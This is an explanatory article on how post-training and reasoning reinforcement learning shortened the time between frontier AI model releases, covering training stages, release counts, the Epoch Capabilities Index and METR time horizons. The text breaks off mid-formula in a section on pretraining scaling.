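# How post-training and reasoning reinforcement learning changed the time between AI model releases

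## How a language model is built and released

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek build these models in stages. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a vast body of text. All later training is called post-training. For about a decade, most progress came from larger pretraining runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Releases have also sped up. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that AI releases were getting faster when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, one week after Anthropic's latest model.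 It is less clear how much the shift to post-training accounts for the shorter intervals.

In September 2024 OpenAI (2024) introduced o1-preview, a model that reasons at length in writing before it answers, and about three months later it previewed the successor, o3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o3 raised the best result by any model from 2% to 25%. The blogger thezvi collected reactions in *o3, Oh My*. Jason Wei of OpenAI contrasted the three months with a "pretraining paradigm of new model every 1-2 years". His colleague Nat McAleese described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning, a method in which the model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked, and said that o3 came from scaling that training further. On this account, OpenAI could improve the model without waiting for another pretraining run.

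The three months between the o1 and o3 announcements understate the gap between the models, because OpenAI had tested o1 for safety before announcing it but announced o3 as that testing began. A researcher known as Davidad pointed out the mismatch, and thezvi put the true gap at four to five months. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported in December 2024 that only safety researchers could apply for access to o3 and that OpenAI had confirmed no public release date. The starting point is also unclear. *How far can reasoning models scale*, an analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, mentions reports that OpenAI had worked on reasoning models since 2023. If so, the work on o1 included inventing the method, which did not have to be repeated for o3. Even five months is short compared with one to two years,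 so the faster pace still needs explaining, but the size of the change depends on what counts as a new model and when one starts counting.

### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

Most commercial developers publish little about how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its model from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Readers can therefore follow the model from raw text to finished product.

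A model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word such as "house" is usually one token, and a rarer one such as "unverifiable" may take three or four. The model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers it uses to predict the next token from the previous ones. The larger version of Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Training adjusts them slightly after each batch of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one moment. A developer can load it later to continue training, and can train several different models from the same checkpoint.

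Researchers count the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb, which Epoch AI uses, is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning stage of Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, used about 460 million tokens and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This stage was unusually small and followed training on worked examples from another company's model, but it shows how little compute a useful post-training stage can take.

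### From raw text to a base model

Developers begin pretraining with parameters that encode nothing and text they have collected, filtered and stripped of duplicates. For Olmo 3, that text was largely web pages, academic papers and code. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information about language and the world but only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web.

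Continued pretraining still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different data. Olmo's developers first trained the base model on a selection rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, a step they call midtraining. They then trained it on long documents, which raised the length of text it can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. They deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the midtraining data, and they judged candidate mixes partly by how well the resulting model responded to post-training. Pretraining and post-training are therefore less separate than their names suggest, since a developer can prepare a base model for reasoning before any reinforcement learning begins.

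### From base model to product

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. The examples for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version, included long chains of thought, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer.

Preference training comes next. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. This suits qualities such as tone or helpfulness, which have no answer key. Ettinger and colleagues used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate round of trial and error. They report that it also improved reasoning beyond what imitation had achieved and better prepared the model for the next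 stage.

In reasoning RL, the reinforcement learning that produced o1, the developer supplies problems and a way to check the results, but does not need to supply worked solutions. The model makes complete attempts, called rollouts. A program compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a verifiable reward. Training then makes the reasoning in successful rollouts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) similarly describes the o1 method as large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. Olmo's version added some prompts without checkable answers, such as general chat.

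The table gives the inputs, outputs and elapsed time of each stage for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Untrained parameters; 5.5 trillion tokens of general text | Base model | About 44 days |
| Continued pretraining | Base model; two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, then 100 billion tokens that include long documents | Stronger base model | About 2.5 days |
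| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model; prompts with good answers | Model that follows instructions and writes out reasoning | About 2 days |
| Preference training | Fine-tuned model; pairs of better and worse answers | Model that favours the better kind of answer | 18 hours of computing, several days in practice |
| Reasoning RL | Preference-trained model; problems with automatic checks | Olmo 3 Think | About 5 days |

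The base model took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Those 56 days exclude the research behind the training recipe, which the team had already worked out on smaller models. Olmo's cluster of 1,024 chips is also tiny by commercial standards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining alone as using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the same ratio of base training to post-training may not hold at that scale.

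Developers evaluate a model throughout this process, generally alternating between training and testing until it meets their specification. Olmo's developers, for example, tried four settings of supervised fine-tuning side by side, then spent about 12 hours testing, merging and confirming the result before moving on. Before release, developers test the final checkpoint again, including for dangerous capabilities, and build a product around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters. Once the product is in use, complaints and failures provide material for further fine-tuning.

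### Which stages a developer can repeat

Every stage after pretraining starts from a checkpoint, so a developer can repeat any of them without repeating pretraining. But each stage builds on the parameters from the previous one, so changing an early stage usually means redoing the later ones. After a new round of continued pretraining, for example, the developer has to redo fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Running the last stage for longer requires only new tests.

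Olmo 3.1 Think is an example of the kind of repetition that takes the least computation, extending an existing training run. After releasing Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the improved model as version 3.1. The extension took roughly 113,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), less than an eighth of the about 977,000 used in the main pretraining run.

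The Chinese company DeepSeek built three models from the same pretrained checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. According to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025), the company fine-tuned the base into the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, and separately applied reinforcement learning to it, without any worked examples, to get R1-Zero. It then collected reasoning samples from R1-Zero and fine-tuned V3-Base on them as the first step in training the third model, R1.

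Distillation is the use of one model's outputs (the teacher's) to train another (the student). DeepSeek-V3 acquired some of R1's skill at reasoning this way. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours to post-training, but that figure excludes the compute used to train R1. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning took about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining. At equal efficiency, that would be around half a million GPU-hours, a hundred times the report's figure for post-training. The student can also be as large as the teacher. V3 and R1 were both trained from V3-Base and have the same number of parameters, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes V3 as the smaller model. Distillation is less useful at the frontier because it needs a capable teacher, so it spreads existing abilities more readily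 than it creates new ones.

### What a new version may contain

A new version may use a new base model, which means the developer has repeated pretraining and every later stage. GPT-5.5 is apparently an example, based on the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. This is a press report, and "fully retrained" doesn't rule out continued pretraining in the versions between.

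A developer can also make a new version by applying new post-training to an old base model, as with Olmo 3.1 Think and DeepSeek-R1. This changes the model's parameters, sometimes enough to alter what it can do, but costs less than training a new base model because the long first stage isn't repeated.

A developer can also offer something new without changing the model's parameters, by altering the settings, instructions or tools around it. The most important setting is test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. When OpenAI released the small reasoning model o3-mini, it let software developers choose among three levels of reasoning effort. A low setting might be enough to reformat a list, while a difficult proof might need a high one. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, o3 scored 75.7% in one configuration and 87.5% in another that used far more computation and,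 according to thezvi, cost more than $1,000 a task. Tools can also add abilities without further training. For example, access to a search engine lets a model answer questions about last week's news. At launch, o1-preview could not browse the web or accept files, but OpenAI said it expected to add both.

In practice, a single launch can combine a new base model, a new round of reinforcement learning and new tools, and the developer may not say how much each contributed.

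Version names are a poor guide to whether a release has a new base model. If The Next Web is right, GPT-5.5 had a fully retrained base model, although GPT-5 did not. OpenAI started a new numbering series with o1 because it considered the model a new level of capability, but it also continued the GPT series. Quartz reported that OpenAI then skipped "o2" out of respect for the telecommunications company Telefónica, which owns a brand of that name. Models that share a name can also have different weights. OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini together, but Goldman described o3-mini as a smaller, distilled model, so their weights must differ.

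A model's behaviour is not a much better guide. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that early testers praised the model's grasp of the structure of a large piece of software. Either better pretraining or more reinforcement learning on programming tasks could produce that. Speed is also weak evidence, since GPT-5.5 produces tokens about as fast as GPT-5.4 did even though, according to The Next Web, it has a new base.

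The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count models by pretraining run rather than by name. In the passage quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes the development that follows. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) takes this to mean that a provider's later work on its own model does not create a new one, although another company that changes the model significantly may take on duties for the modified version. By that count, DeepSeek-V3, R1-Zero and R1 are one model, and Olmo 3 Think and Olmo 3.1 Think are another. The rule is convenient for assigning legal duties, but as a measure of progress it would miss every gain from post-training. Outsiders can also apply it only when the developer discloses which pretraining run a release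 is based on. The Allen Institute and DeepSeek have done so, but much less is public about most leading commercial models.

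## How much shorter the intervals became and how much each release gained

Most claims about the pace of releases therefore rely on version names and dates, and several dates could be used to measure the interval from o1 to o3.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and announced o3 on 20 December, 99 days later. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, 216 days (about seven months) after o1-preview. The interval is shorter when measured from the finished version of o1. Epoch AI dates that model's publication to 5 December 2024, 132 days before o3's release, and the version it tested to 17 December, 120 days before.

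Only the 99-day figure supports "three months", and it runs from the public release of the o1 preview to the announcement of o3, which the public could not yet use. Between public releases, the interval is seven months from the preview or about four from the finished o1. Four months seems fairer because it compares two finished models, and it is close to thezvi's estimate of four to five. Announcement dates can be very misleading, since OpenAI announced o3 only 15 days after it released the full o1.

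The older pace is just as hard to measure. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a gap of 426 days, which fits Jason Wei's "1-2 years". But OpenAI updated GPT-4 several times in between, and counting those updates makes the early intervals much shorter.

### Counting releases at four developers

The table below counts each new version number or series name once, on the day its first full-size model became available. This resembles the category of mainline numbered releases in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The table leaves out models labelled "mini" or "nano", OpenAI's "Pro" editions, and the programming models that DeepSeek released before its numbered series. Google's Flash models are smaller than its Pro models, but they count when they are the first to carry a number, because some have scored about as high as Google's previous best. Later editions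 of the same model do not count, and the table treats GPT-4 Turbo as an edition of GPT-4.

The release dates come from Epoch AI and its related datasets and run up to 13 August 2026. Each of the last three columns covers a full year ending on that day.

| Developer | 14 March to 13 August 2023 | Year to 13 August 2024 | Year to 13 August 2025 | Year to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (14 Mar) | GPT-4o (13 May) | o1-preview (12 Sep), GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), GPT-4.1 (14 Apr), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug) | GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 (9 Jul) |
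| Anthropic | Claude 2 (11 Jul) | Claude 2.1 (21 Nov), Claude 3 (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 (20 Jun) | Claude 3.7 (24 Feb), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude 4.1 (5 Aug) | Claude 4.5 (29 Sep), Claude 4.6 (5 Feb), Claude 4.7 (16 Apr), Claude 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) |
| Google | PaLM 2 (17 May) | Gemini 1.0 (13 Dec), Gemini 1.5 (14 May) | Gemini 2.0 (11 Dec), Gemini 2.5 (31 Mar) | Gemini 3 (18 Nov), Gemini 3.1 (19 Feb), Gemini 3.5 (19 May), Gemini 3.6 (21 Jul), Gemini 3.7 (13 Aug) |
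| DeepSeek | None | V2 (7 May) | V2.5 (6 Sep), V3 (26 Dec), R1 (20 Jan) | V3.1 (21 Aug), V3.2 (29 Sep), V4 (24 Apr) |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 13 | 19 |

By this count, each developer released a model with a new version number about every seven months on average in the year to August 2024, and about every two and a half months in the year to August 2026. OpenAI's pace changed the most, from one release to six. After GPT-5, the intervals between its releases ranged from 28 to 98 days. Anthropic went from three releases to five, and only its most recent intervals are very short. DeepSeek released three numbered models in each of the last two years, with a gap of almost seven months before V4.

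Some of the dates could be off by days or weeks. For example, Epoch AI's datasets give two release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 March and 9 April 2025. Errors of that size barely affect yearly totals, but they matter for an interval of 28 days.

Whether updates are counted matters more. Counting the dated updates of the models in the table adds three releases in the year to August 2024: two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and one update of GPT-4o. It adds nine in the following year, including the finished o1, a second Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and new versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. It adds three in the last year, all from DeepSeek. The totals become 10, 22 and 22 instead of 7, 13 and 19. Epoch AI also lists two versions of GPT-4o from early 2025 that ran behind the ChatGPT interface. Counting them would raise the middle total to 24.

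The intervals still shortened, but the release rate came closer to doubling than tripling, and all of the increase had happened by August 2025. OpenAI's rate rose one and a half times, from four releases a year to six, rather than sixfold. The change after August 2025 was partly in naming. OpenAI had issued updates to GPT-4o under the same name with a new date, but it gave GPT-5's successors their own numbers. The early totals may also be too low, because Epoch AI scores only models with at least four benchmark results, and few people probably tested the minor updates from 2023.

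Another measure of the pace is how long the top-ranked model keeps its lead. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's ranking for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that led between then and the end of June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads was o1's, at 98 days. This measure depends on the number of strong competitors as well as on how often each one releases. It also counts changes of leader by even a small margin, and Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

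Releases can also bunch together without raising the top score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, noted in July 2026 that four of the ten highest-scoring models on its index had launched since 8 July. None of them overtook Claude Fable 5, which had held first place since 9 June, but its lead had narrowed from four points to one.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

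The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model, so we can compare how much better each model was as well as count releases. No single benchmark can measure this improvement over several years, because a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026 would have given nearly all the models of 2023 a score close to zero.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical model similar to those that psychologists use to score exams whose questions vary in difficulty. Each AI model has an unknown capability *c*, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *d* and steepness *a*. In its usual form, the relation between them is

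expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 should then score about 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 155 should score about 73%. In practice only the scores are known, so Epoch AI looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that together best reproduce them. Two models can be compared even if they haven't been run on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks.

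The scale has no natural zero or maximum, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so a 20-point difference is the gap between those two models.

Each score has a margin of error, which Epoch AI estimates by recalculating the index many times on resampled data. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.4 scored 156.5, with a 90% interval from 154.6 to 158.4. Scores also shift between editions because new models and test results change the fit for everything else. GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used models released up to December 2025, then 153.8 in the July 2026 edition and 153.3 in September. Gemini 3 Pro scored above GPT-5.2 in the oldest of these editions and slightly below it in the newest.

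The intervals do not account for biases in the benchmarks themselves. A developer can train a model to do well on particular tests, and may report only the flattering results. Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which helps with selective reporting but less with training to the test. Specialised models may also score low despite being very good at the task they were built for.

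### What each release gained

The table below uses only the September 2026 edition. The yearly figure is what the gain would be over 365 days at the same rate.

| Step | Days | Gain in ECI points | Points per year | 90% interval before | 90% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 426 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 124.2–130.7 |
| o1-preview to o3 | 216 | 11.3 | 19.1 | 132.2–139.3 | 145.3–148.5 |
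| GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 | 126 | 3.3 | 9.6 | Fixed at 150 | 151.7–155.1 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 84 | 3.2 | 13.8 | 151.7–155.1 | 154.6–158.4 |

The step from o1-preview to o3 is by far the largest. Only that step and the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 clearly changed the score by more than the margin of error. The step from o1-preview to o3 also skips the finished o1, which accounts for 6.9 of the 11.3 points.

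The last row skips GPT-5.3 Codex. Counting it splits the 3.2 points into 2.9 over 56 days and 0.3 over 28 days, or rates of 19 and then 3.5 points a year. OpenAI's progress probably did not slow that sharply in February 2026. The uncertainty interval for GPT-5.3 Codex's score is six points wide, from 153.7 to 159.7, so the 0.3 points could easily be a larger gain or a small loss. The July 2026 Epoch AI edition gives different gains for the same models: 3.8 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, 2.1 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3 Codex, and 0.4 from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4.

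Short intervals magnify these errors. A one-point error in a score changes the yearly rate by less than one point over 426 days, but by 13 points over 28 days. Yearly rates calculated from one release to the next are therefore nearly useless once releases come a month apart.

In the 336 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, whose strongest version is called Sol, OpenAI released six new version numbers and gained 11.1 points. The average gain per release was 1.8 points, less than the 2.6 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But because releases came more often, the gain per year was 12 points, up from 2.2. A buyer who compared each GPT-5 version only with the previous one might reasonably have found the upgrades unimpressive, and still have ended the year with a far better model.

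Anthropic's releases in the first half of 2026 are similar. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.9 points above Opus 4.6, and the uncertainty intervals for their scores were almost the same. Opus 4.8 added another 1.8 points, and Claude Fable 5, released twelve days later, added 4.8 more. The total gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 was 7.5 points in 124 days, and the uncertainty intervals for those two scores do not overlap.

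Epoch AI estimates that the best models have recently gained 14 ECI points a year, and the uncertainty interval around GPT-5.4's score is 3.7 points wide. At that rate, a gain of 3.7 points takes about 14 weeks, so models released a month or two apart will usually have overlapping intervals even when each is a real improvement. Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in ability. Models are often scored on many of the same tests, so some of the error is common to both, and a direct comparison on those tests can detect a smaller difference.

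Version names are a poor guide to the size of a gain. DeepSeek's August 2026 update of V4 Pro kept the old name but scored 5.9 points above the April original, a larger gain than OpenAI made from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The second Claude 3.5 Sonnet also kept its name and gained 4.3 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash had new version numbers but scored slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may be a good result for a smaller model but did not raise Google's best score.

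The early updates to GPT-4 brought very little improvement. The June 2023 version scored about four points below the original, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. The first GPT-4 Turbo was level with the original, and the April 2024 version was 1.4 points above it. Including these updates makes OpenAI's early releases look more frequent, but the gain was still 2.6 points over fourteen months. The scores are stronger evidence of a real change after 2024 than the release dates are.

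### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled professional about two hours, which the model typically finishes several times faster.

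These estimates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January of that year.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 update | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
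| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

The first two rows, like the ECI, show that the early GPT-4 updates changed little. From 2025 each model has a longer horizon than the one before it, but the confidence intervals of every neighbouring pair overlap. The intervals for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months apart, still overlap slightly, while those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, are well separated.

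That is about what one would expect from the width of the intervals. The upper end of GPT-5's interval is four times the lower end. METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and at that pace a fourfold increase takes almost nine months. GPT-5.4 came out 84 days after GPT-5.2, so at the same pace its horizon would be only about 1.6 times as long.

Comparing o1-preview with o3 requires METR's older set of tasks. In the figures that Epoch AI reproduces, o1-preview has a horizon of 22 minutes (confidence interval 12 to 41) and o3 has a horizon of 91 minutes (46 to 163). The horizon roughly quadrupled in seven months, and the confidence intervals narrowly avoid overlapping. As on the ECI, the early reasoning models gained more than the releases around them.

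The growth rate depends on the choice of tasks and the start date. METR estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 165 days with its older task set and 131 days with the newer one. Measured from 2024, the doubling time on the newer set is 89 days. Over the whole period from 2019, it is about seven months. These rates predate March, when METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the true growth was somewhat slower than the January figures suggest.

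The tests also have too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a program can score the results, whereas most jobs depend on colleagues, background knowledge and goals that are hard to score. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, so a doubling of the time horizon does not show how much more of an ordinary job a model can do.

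Frequent releases make this kind of testing harder to keep current. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, and publication can come much later. METR added GPT-5.2 to its chart on 4 February 2026, 55 days after the model came out, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex the next day. METR's May update still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both released in April. An estimate of gain per release based on time horizons alone would therefore omit several releases.

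### Whether progress itself sped up

A developer could release more often without improving its models any faster. If its models gained 12 ECI points a year, it could publish one model with a 12-point gain or twelve with one-point gains, and the yearly progress would be the same. Customers would get the improvements sooner with twelve releases, which could be worth a good deal to them.

Frequent releases can create a false impression of acceleration. A trend line through record-setting models has more points in busy periods, so those periods carry more weight in the fit. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between successive records and taking a value for every day, which gives each day the same weight. Its main conclusions held under this method and three others.

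Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results left out of the fit. Three measures showed clear acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best description was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not prove one sharp break.

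With newer data, Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 ECI points a year and reasoning models by 14. When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. That jump alone equals about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet at a single point, and found that the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024. That was five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and even the late end of the 90% interval for the date, 19 August, falls before the release. Taken literally, the acceleration began before the public had any reasoning model to use.

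A jump in September may have pulled the estimated bend to an earlier date, because the method uses lines that must meet and so cannot represent a sudden jump. But some of the early speed-up could be real, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record in June 2024 without being a reasoning model. The estimates are also imprecise. The interval for the bend stretches back to March 2023, and the interval for the increase in speed runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for exactly when it did.

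The two lines also don't isolate the effect of reasoning RL. For simplicity, Epoch AI classifies every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one. By the later period, developers were also using more computation for both reinforcement learning and each answer, and any other improvements made during those months would contribute to the steeper line too.

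The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, but also warns that it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a program can check the answer. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

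## Why a new pretraining run takes so long

The one to two years that Jason Wei gave for a new pretrained model is much longer than the training run itself. Epoch AI estimates that the main run for GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. In a conversation that OpenAI recorded after the launch, quoted in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, some of the people who built the model said that the project had begun about two years earlier and that they had worked on it for a year before the run started. On these figures, the run took between an eighth and a quarter of the project.

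### Preparing for the run

A much larger model usually needs a larger cluster of chips, and building one takes time. OpenAI's team started on GPT-4.5 knowing that a big new cluster was on its way. Even that was not enough. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had the necessary compute, so the company spread the training over several and changed the software it had used for GPT-4. (The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes this part of the conversation at length.)

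Developers also have to prepare the training text. Meta described this work in unusual detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its paper on a family of openly released models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 405B. Meta extracted text from web pages, removed duplicate pages and lines, and used smaller models to rate its quality. To choose the proportions of code, mathematics and other material, Meta trained several small models on one mixture, used the results to predict how a large model would perform, and repeated this for other mixtures. It then checked the best mixture by training a larger model on it.

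Meta also used small models to choose the size of the big one. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who trains a larger model has to use less text. Meta tried many combinations, with models from 40 million to 16 billion parameters and budgets up to 10²² FLOP, and found the best balance at each budget. It then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 3,800 times the budget of its largest test. This gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta settled on 405 billion and 15.6 trillion. A mistake in such a long extrapolation could have spoiled the main run, which helps explain why developers spend so long on tests. OpenAI carried out several "very large de-risking runs" before GPT-4.5.

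Research as a whole costs far more than the final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that final runs took about 12% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

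The OpenAI estimate is rough because it relies on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and on a guess about how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. It also covers all research, including work on reasoning models, so it does not show how much OpenAI spent preparing GPT-4.5.

### The main run

The length of the run itself is easier to calculate:

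run time = total FLOP / (number of chips × achieved FLOP per second per chip).

The achieved speed is well below the advertised one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which managed about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 41% of its theoretical maximum. The calculation is therefore

3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 million seconds ≈ 67 days.

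This estimate assumes that every chip works without a break. Meta reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the elapsed time, which raises the estimate to at most 75 days. But Meta also lists a stage on only 8,192 chips, and at that stage's reported speed the whole job would have taken about 125 days. The real run therefore probably took longer than the simple estimate.

Each chip has to finish its share of a step before the others can move on, so one failure can stop the entire job, which then restarts from a saved checkpoint. Meta counted 466 interruptions over 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these, and faults in the GPUs' main memory caused another 72. Software bugs and network equipment were among the next most common causes. Automatic systems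 handled nearly all the interruptions, and staff had to step in significantly only three times.

Meta's experience suggests that a well-prepared team loses days to faults, not months. Training is harder on newer hardware. The team behind Salamandra, a family of open models from Spain, used a cluster that had never been in regular use. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), staff had to submit a new job by hand after an error unless they had already queued one. Excluding lost time, the 7-billion-parameter model took 49 days to train, and the team expected the 40-billion-parameter one to take about 215. OpenAI's staff also recalled high failure rates early in the GPT-4.5 run, before they understood the new machines. Their status tracker at first projected that the run would finish in about two years, but the date moved earlier as they fixed problems during training.

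Larger clusters also fail more often because they have more parts. At Meta's rate of failure per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an unexpected interruption about every half hour.

### From the end of the run to a release

After the main stage, Meta used about 800 billion more tokens to increase, in six steps, the length of text the model could handle. Six rounds of post-training followed, each of which needed new human judgements of the latest version's answers. Meta released the finished model in July 2024, a year after Llama 2. It dates Llama 2's training to between January and July 2023 (*Llama 2*, 2023). GPT-4.5 was released about five months after its main run ended, if Epoch AI's dates are right.

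Even if each base model takes two years, a developer can release them less than two years apart by collecting data and testing ideas for the next model while the current one is still training. But that requires spare people and chips, and OpenAI's staff said GPT-4.5 needed hundreds of people and almost the whole company's effort.

### Why larger gains need much more compute

Researchers measure progress in pretraining by the loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss falls as compute rises, roughly according to a power law:

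loss = a × (compute)^(−b),

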